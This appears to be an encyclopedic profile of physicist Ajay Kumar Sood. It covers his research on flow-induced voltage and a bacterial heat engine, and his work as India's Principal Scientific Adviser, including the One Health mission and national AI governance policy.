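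In 2025, Hikaru Takeda and co-workers also found a current that rose linearly with flow speed, using deionised water flowing over graphene. The current was about 1 nanoampere for each metre per second of flow. Sutter, Gispert and colleagues (2026), in *Fluctuation-induced and quantum effects in nanofluidic transport*, calculated that water could produce this current without ions, by dragging the charges directly, if it slips slightly over the graphene. Water molecules are positive at one end and negative at the other, so their jostling also creates fluctuating electric fields. This resembles the Bengaluru theory of 2004, with water molecules in place of ions.

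*Water at the molecular frontier* (Bonn, Bocquet and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2003 paper as one of several hints that moving water can exchange momentum with electrons in a solid. Lydéric Bocquet is also an author of the papers on the droplet experiment and the calculation about Takeda's device, so the three papers are not independent judgements. Takeru Okada, who worked with Takeda, told the physics publisher AIP in 2025 that "many aspects remain unknown".

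Flow can clearly produce electrical signals in carbon, probably in several ways. The logarithmic relation between voltage and flow speed reported in 2003 is the least settled part. It was measured in a dense mat of nanotubes with complicated flow between them, and no one has convincingly derived it from that structure. Later signals from graphene show that a one-dimensional conductor is not essential, though it may help.

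### Gas flow and the "Sood effect"

Sood and Ghosh's 2004 paper on gas flow describes a different phenomenon, which doesn't require ions in the gas or a solid made of nanotubes. When gas blows at an angle onto a solid, its speed and pressure vary along the surface. The gas warms slightly where it slows down and is compressed, and cools where it speeds up and expands, so one end of the solid becomes warmer than the other. A temperature difference along a conductor produces a voltage through the Seebeck effect. Nitrogen brought to rest from 10 metres per second warms by only about 0.05 degrees, but the warming increases with the square of the speed.

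This explanation has been much less controversial. *Design and Development of Surface Modified p and n Type Silicon Sensor* (2014) applied it to nitrogen blowing over coated silicon. *Enhanced Gas-Flow-Induced Voltage in Graphene* (2011) reported that gas arriving at 45 degrees produced about twenty times as much voltage in a single layer of graphene as in graphite.

Both phenomena have been called the "Sood effect". The Japanese speaker's biography of about 2010 used the name for gas flow. ThePrint, an Indian news site, used it for liquids when it reported Sood's appointment as PSA, and wrongly described the liquid as passing "through" the nanotubes, when it flowed over a bundle of them. Physicists generally write of flow-induced voltage or drag instead, which is clearer and fairer to Ghosh, the first author of the 2003 and 2004 papers on liquid flow and Sood's co-author on the gas-flow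 paper.

### Patents and pacemakers

By October 2005, the Indian Institute of Science team had licensed the gas-flow technology exclusively to Trident Metrologies, an American start-up, according to Science|Business' *Nanotubes that go with the flow in Bangalore* (2005). Trident was to develop a prototype and sell it, perhaps to chip makers and gas pipeline operators. The team also held a US patent on the liquid-flow technology, was still looking for licensees for it, and had applied for two more patents on nanotube vibration sensors. There is no clear public record of a product from any of these technologies.

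Sood told Science|Business that a device inside a blood vessel could very likely power a pacemaker. Newspapers had already taken up the idea, and IISc's *Liquid Flow Sensor* page lists an October 2002 headline, "Bangalore scientist makes hearts beat without battery". But a pacemaker needs roughly 10 microwatts, more than either of the devices could supply. Persson and colleagues estimated the resistance of the 2003 bundle at about 50 ohms, so even at 10 millivolts it could deliver at most half a microwatt. The 2004 device would have produced about a millionth of a microwatt at 1 centimetre per second. Sensors were a more realistic use, and in the same interview Sood called power generation a "futuristic" application.

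### The bacterial heat engine

A heat engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and gives up the rest to something cold. In 2012 Valentin Blickle and Clemens Bechinger made one from a single plastic bead in water. In *A Micrometer-sized Heat Engine Operating Between Bacterial Reservoirs* (2016), Krishnamurthy, the biophysicist Subho Ghosh and colleagues put swimming bacteria in the water. Sood is the paper's last author.

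A focused laser beam held a bead 5 micrometres wide, pulling it back towards the centre like a spring. Bacteria kept bumping into the bead, and they swam harder when the water was warmer. The team took the bead through a version of the Stirling cycle:

1. At 290 kelvin (17 °C), they made the trap stiffer over 7 seconds, from 18.6 to 31.1 piconewtons per micrometre. This corresponds to compressing the gas in an ordinary engine.
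2. They warmed the water to 313 kelvin (40 °C) over 4 seconds.
3. They relaxed the trap over 7 seconds while the livelier bacteria pushed the bead outwards.
4. They cooled the water again over 4 seconds.

With the most active bacteria, the bead moved as much in the warm stage as it would have in ordinary water at about 5,500 kelvin, and as much in the cool stage as it would have at about 2,300 kelvin. The engine produced over a hundred times as much power as it did without bacteria. Its output was work only in the thermodynamic sense, since nobody had found a way to use it.

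Krishnamurthy and colleagues also made a bolder claim about efficiency, the share of the heat that becomes work. For a slow engine of this type in ordinary water, it is

ε = ε_C / (1 + ε_C / ln(k_max / k_min))

where ε_C is 1 minus the ratio of the cold temperature to the hot one, and k_max and k_min are the greatest and least stiffness of the trap. The formula gives about 6% without bacteria and 27% for temperatures of 5,500 and 2,300 kelvin. Even with an infinitely hot reservoir it cannot exceed 34%. The bacterial engine did exceed this limit, and the team attributed its performance largely to rare, large displacements of the bead, which are more common than in the bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution that heat alone produces.

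Theorists soon questioned this explanation. The energy of a bead in such a trap is ½kx², where k is the trap's stiffness and x is the bead's distance from the centre, so the average work depends only on the average of x². Rare large displacements raise that average, but a bell-shaped distribution with the same average would yield just as much work. Ruben Zakine and co-authors analysed such engines in detail in *Stochastic Stirling Engine Operating in Contact with Active Baths* (2017) and found that they perform either as well as their ordinary counterparts or worse, depending on how one defines a step at constant temperature.

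The definition of efficiency matters too. The one printed in the 2016 paper divides the work by the heat taken in during step 3 alone, whereas the formula also counts the heat from step 2. Under the printed definition, the limit for 5,500 and 2,300 kelvin would be 58%, so a result above 34% would not be surprising. Neither definition counts the food that the bacteria burn, so the engine does not violate the second law of thermodynamics.

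Sood's group later tested part of the question. *Tuning the performance of a micrometer-sized Stirling engine through reservoir engineering* (2021) replaced the bacteria with artificial noise whose statistics the experimenters could choose. When run slowly, the engine with non-Gaussian noise behaved like an ordinary one, as theory predicted. This makes the original explanation for the high efficiency hard to defend, although bacteria, unlike this noise, push in the same direction for about a second at a time. The paper is also one of the few that state what Sood did. He helped to design the experiments and commented on the text, while a colleague with the initials N.R. made the measurements and analysed the data.

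### Chaotic flow and flocking grains

Rheochaos is irregular flow in a soft material under steady shear, at speeds far too low for ordinary turbulence. Ranjini Bandyopadhyay, Geetha Basappa and Sood reported it in 2000 in a soapy solution whose molecules assemble into long, flexible threads. They sheared the solution at a constant rate, but the stress rose and fell without settling or repeating. They found that small differences grew exponentially, which distinguishes chaos from random noise. The threads align, break and re-form as they flow, which changes the liquid's resistance to shear and, in turn, the flow.

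In *Flocking at a distance in active granular matter* (2014), Nitin Kumar, Harsh Soni, Sriram Ramaswamy and Sood scattered tapered metal rods a few millimetres long among small round beads on a vibrating plate. The taper made each rod move along its length, while the beads only jiggled. With enough beads on the plate, the rods began to travel in the same direction even when they were far apart. A moving rod drags beads with it, and the stream of beads turns other rods as wind turns a weathercock. Simulations and a theory reproduced the change from disorder to flocking, so this is one of the better understood results in Sood's work on driven matter.

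## Principal Scientific Adviser since 2022

Sood was already advising the government while he did much of this research. He served on the Scientific Advisory Council to the Prime Minister from 2009 to 2014, almost entirely under Manmohan Singh's Congress-led government. He then sat on PM-STIAC under Narendra Modi from 2018 to March 2022, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, so he advised governments led by two rival parties.

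In March 2019, while Sood was an ordinary member of PM-STIAC, the PSA's office announced nine national missions, on subjects including quantum technology, artificial intelligence, electric vehicles, biodiversity and the deep ocean. He therefore already knew the programme from serving on the council when he took it over, and some of his office's work since 2022 began under his predecessor.

### Appointment and term

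That predecessor was the biologist K. VijayRaghavan, whose term the government had extended by a year, to 2 April 2022, as The Wire Science reported. On 20 April the personnel ministry issued an order appointing Sood for three years, according to The Hindu's *Ajay Kumar Sood appointed Principal Scientific Advisor*. The Appointments Committee of the Cabinet had decided to appoint Sood, who was 70. The order, which Deccan Herald quoted, offered him the "usual terms and conditions".

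The three years from that order ended in April 2025. Sood was still speaking as PSA on 27 October 2026, in an interview for IANS's *PM Modi's vision essential for science and technology growth* (2026), so the government must have extended or renewed his appointment. The same committee usually does this by issuing a further order, as it did for VijayRaghavan.

### What the office can and cannot do

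Sood is the fourth PSA. The first was A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, who had led India's missile programme and later became president, and the second was the nuclear physicist Rajagopala Chidambaram, who held the post for 16 years. Chidambaram had the rank of a minister of state. The PSA now ranks with the cabinet secretary, India's most senior civil servant, a change that led to questions in the press in 2018 about whether the government was downgrading the office. Rank matters because the PSA has to persuade ministries that do not report to him.

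The office is meant to give the prime minister and cabinet what The Hindu called "pragmatic and objective advice", and to work with departments, research institutions and industry on putting science to use. These tasks can conflict, because an adviser who helps to run a programme will find it harder to tell the prime minister that it is failing.

PM-STIAC supports both tasks. Its early members included former heads of the space agency and the defence research organisation, an army doctor, a Princeton mathematician and the chairman of a large forging company. The council reviews a field, identifies what is holding it back and recommends government action, often a mission that several ministries carry out together. It then follows the mission's progress. Its approval gives a proposal weight, but the ministries keep their own budgets, staff and power to make rules, and large or unusual spending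 goes to the cabinet.

### The National One Health Mission

One Health is the idea that governments should monitor disease in people, animals and the environment together. About 75% of new human diseases originate in animals, according to De Sarkar's *India Steps Up Disease Surveillance with National One Health Initiative* (2025). India has split this surveillance between departments. The animal husbandry department monitored pigs and the environment ministry monitored bats, according to the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Research Update on the New Strains of Communicable Diseases*. The health ministry's own network monitors more than 33 diseases in people across all 36 states and territories. A virus such as Nipah, which can pass from bats to pigs and from pigs to people, falls under all three bodies.

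An office without a department of its own can be useful for this kind of problem. PM-STIAC cleared the mission, and 13 departments worked on it. The PSA's office says in *National One Health Mission* that it steers the mission, but the Indian Council of Medical Research, a government body under the health ministry, is to carry it out.

The mission also received money from elsewhere. On 1 January 2024 the government approved a research and development programme for it, according to an official release quoted in KRC Times' *Cabinet approves post of director for National Institute for One Health*. An answer to a parliamentary question, held in the Parliament Digital Library, gives the sum as ₹386.86 crore (about 3.87 billion rupees, or 46 million US dollars at the time). The programme covers disease surveillance, research, shared data and preparation for pandemics.

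On 29 February 2024 the cabinet, chaired by Modi, approved a post of director for a new National Institute of One Health in Nagpur. The director also leads the mission. Sood could not create the post himself, even though it costs only about 3.56 million rupees a year, less than a thousandth of the programme's budget. He could argue for the mission publicly, and did so in an article for The Hindu that April.

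Visible progress after that was slow. In November 2025, 22 months after the government approved the money, De Sarkar still described India as "set to launch" the mission, and gave a slightly lower figure of ₹383 crore. A formal launch can come long after work begins, so the work itself may have been less delayed than the launch. Approvals and budgets don't show whether India now detects outbreaks sooner, which is the most important measure of the mission.

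### Shared journals and computers

Indian universities and laboratories used to buy journal subscriptions separately or in groups, and the poorer ones had access to few journals. In 2020 the PSA's office and the Department of Science and Technology prepared a draft national science policy, which proposed that the government negotiate one subscription for the whole country. On 25 November 2024 the cabinet approved One Nation One Subscription, with ₹6,000 crore (60 billion rupees) for 2025 to 2027. It gives public universities and research institutions access to nearly 13,000 journals.

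The sum is more than fifteen times the One Health budget. The education ministry, not Sood's office, runs the scheme. The proposal dates from VijayRaghavan's time as PSA and became policy during Sood's.

His office has since applied the idea of sharing to computing. In December 2025 it published a white paper on widening access to AI infrastructure, which it wants India to treat as a shared national resource, according to Telecom Live's *Whit Paper*. The white paper is the first in a series on AI policy meant to inform public debate. It is advisory, and the ministries remain responsible for buying the computers.

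### Research funding and self-reliance

India spends about 0.7% of its gross domestic product on research and development, compared with more than 2.5% in China and around 3.5% in the United States. This is perhaps the most common complaint about Indian science policy, and Sood accepts the figure. In *Future of science in India is bright* (2025), an interview with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras magazine Shaastra, he said that everyone would like the ratio to rise. He added that spending had more than doubled in absolute terms because the economy had grown.

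That is only a partial answer, because if the ratio stays the same, research spending has grown only as fast as everything else, and part of the doubling in rupees is inflation. Sood did not blame the government for this. He called the competition for public money "a zero-sum game" in which the government's policies decide the priorities.

Sood pointed out that almost 65% of India's research spending comes from the central government and about 35% from private companies, a share he called modest by international standards, while the states contribute almost nothing. On these figures, the central government spends about 0.46% of GDP on research and companies about 0.25%. If the government's share of GDP stayed the same, companies would have to more than double theirs to bring the country to 1%. Sood's diagnosis is therefore reasonable, but it leaves open how the government could persuade companies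 to spend so much more.

Sood wants scientists to do basic research of the highest quality while keeping "an agile mind" about its uses. He believes the time between a discovery and a product is shrinking, and gave quantum technology as his example. He dated quantum mechanics to Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom and quantum technology to about 15 years ago. That gap is nearly a century, so the example does little to support the trend. It also leaves out the transistor and the laser, which depend on quantum mechanics and are both more than 60 years old. Sood's own experience was mixed. The magazine credits him with commercial applications, but his licensed gas-flow technology has not led to any known product.

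In the interview, he predicted that quantum technology and AI would remain important for another 50 years and that farming would change with the climate. He called nuclear fusion "the sleeping tiger" but declined to give a date. By October 2026 he had singled out cell and gene therapy as the new frontier in medicine, since doctors now use it well beyond rare diseases.

Sood told Shaastra that closer work between universities, industry and government would give India "technological sovereignty". The term usually means the ability to make or obtain important technologies without depending on the goodwill of other countries. Sood did not say which technologies India should make itself and which it could safely buy. Choosing between them is the hard part of such a policy, because a country that spends 0.7% of GDP on research cannot lead in everything. In October 2026 he again linked science to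 making India "Aatmanirbhar", or self-reliant, a slogan of Modi's government.

In the same conversation with IANS, Sood called Modi's support for science "absolutely essential" and said "we have been inspired by his vision". He was speaking before a government science conference that Modi was due to open, so praise was to be expected. A PSA also needs the prime minister's trust, and may be much franker in private. Sood's public statements are therefore good evidence of which policies he is willing to defend, but they reveal little about his private advice.

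### The AI guidelines of November 2025

Sood formally unveiled the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, but they belong to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) (Press Information Bureau, 2025). A committee formed in July 2025 wrote them under Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at IIT Madras, according to a news report reproduced in LexisNexis' *India’s new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025).

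Sood's main contribution was heading the broader group that worked on an earlier framework, which the government released for consultation in January 2025. Ravindran's committee then changed it significantly. Sood publicly endorsed the final text, but no particular provision of it can be attributed to him.

The guidelines set out seven principles, among them trust, equity, accountability and safety, and largely leave companies to follow them without new legal duties. At the launch, Sood summed up their spirit as "Do No Harm", according to News On AIR's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines to Promote Safe and Responsible AI* (2025). He also said that India was concentrating on "sandboxes", in which companies can test new products under a regulator's supervision, often with looser rules, and on reducing risk flexibly.

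Taken literally, "Do No Harm" is hard to follow, since almost any widely used technology harms somebody. Sood's emphasis on flexibility suggests he meant it as a guide for weighing risks. A company would still need to know which harms count, how likely a harm must be before it matters, and who must pay for it. Laws and courts usually settle such questions, but companies following a voluntary principle must decide most of them themselves.

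### Legal duties built into AI systems

Sood's office set out a fuller approach on 23 January 2026 in a white paper, *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework*. IANS's *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance* describes the approach as a mix of existing laws, industry-specific rules, technical controls and new institutions. "Techno-legal" means that developers build legal requirements into the design of an AI system, so that the system helps enforce them.

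Suppose the law lets a bank use a customer's data only for the purpose the customer agreed to. Normally, a regulator would investigate a breach after somebody complained. In a techno-legal system, each record could carry a label with the agreed purpose. The software would refuse any request that did not match the label and log every request so that an auditor could check later.

The office wants controls of this kind at five stages of a system's life, starting with data collection. *Top 14 Insights from "Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance"*, a summary by the law firm AMLEGALS, lists the scheme's four foundations: standard automated checks, audit trails that make people accountable, public infrastructure that keeps the cost of compliance low, and readiness for future technology. The public infrastructure could matter a great deal to small companies, which cannot afford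 large legal departments.

AI systems change after their release, reach huge numbers of people and operate across borders. The office therefore considers traditional "command-and-control" laws insufficient against deepfakes, bias, breaches of privacy and similar risks, according to a summary by Independent Directors Databank (2026), a government-backed register of company directors. The office would instead rely on existing Indian laws, including the Information Technology Act, the criminal code and the 2023 data protection act, and on the rules of bodies such as the central bank. It also argued against a separate AI law, Bansal (2026) reported in *Why India's Latest AI Governance White Paper Rejects a Standalone AI Law*.

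In a statement on the white paper, Sood called a robust framework essential to technological progress and said that the approach "embeds legal, technical, and institutional safeguards into AI systems by design", according to Public TV. The plan would expand his role by making the PSA chair of an AI Governance Group that coordinates the ministries.

Technical controls suit some duties much better than others. Software can easily check whether a record carries the right label or a video has a watermark, but not whether a decision was fair, because people disagree about what fairness requires and the answer often depends on facts outside the system. A careful company may install the controls willingly, but a careless one needs a legal reason, and existing laws provide one only for the harms they already cover.

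### Voluntary rules or a dedicated law

Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, makes the opposing case with an example from the state of Telangana. A widow in Hyderabad lost her subsidised rice because a government computer system had confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. Thousands of families lost benefits through the same system and had to prove they were poor. No law required an official to explain the decision or review it.

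The case shows a gap in the techno-legal approach. The Telangana system applied a rule automatically, as the approach recommends, but used the wrong facts. An audit trail might have helped the widow show where the mistake lay, but she would still have needed a legal right to see it and an official legally required to correct the mistake. The case is a weaker argument for a law specifically on AI, because a general right to challenge automated welfare decisions would have helped her just as much.

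Pattanaik also objects that most of India's rules for AI come from one ministry, without a vote in Parliament, so the ministry can drop them as easily as it makes them. In March 2024, MeitY told companies to get permission before releasing "unreliable" AI models, then abandoned the requirement about two weeks later after the industry protested. Since February 2026, India has required labels on deepfakes, its first binding rules specifically for AI. But these rules are aimed mostly at companies, and Pattanaik wants a law that also binds the state.

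The government has also moved in this direction. MeitY said in November 2025 that India did not need a separate AI law, and Sood's office took the same position in its January white paper. In July 2026, however, the ministry's top official told reporters that it was probably time to consider "a separate legislation". The remark was cautious and far from a bill, but it undercut one of the white paper's main conclusions.

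The techno-legal idea could survive the change, since Parliament could pass a law requiring the controls the white paper describes. Such a law would be compatible with Sood's quoted remarks from November 2025 and January 2026, in which he praised flexibility and safeguards built in by design. The explicit argument against separate legislation came from his office's white paper.
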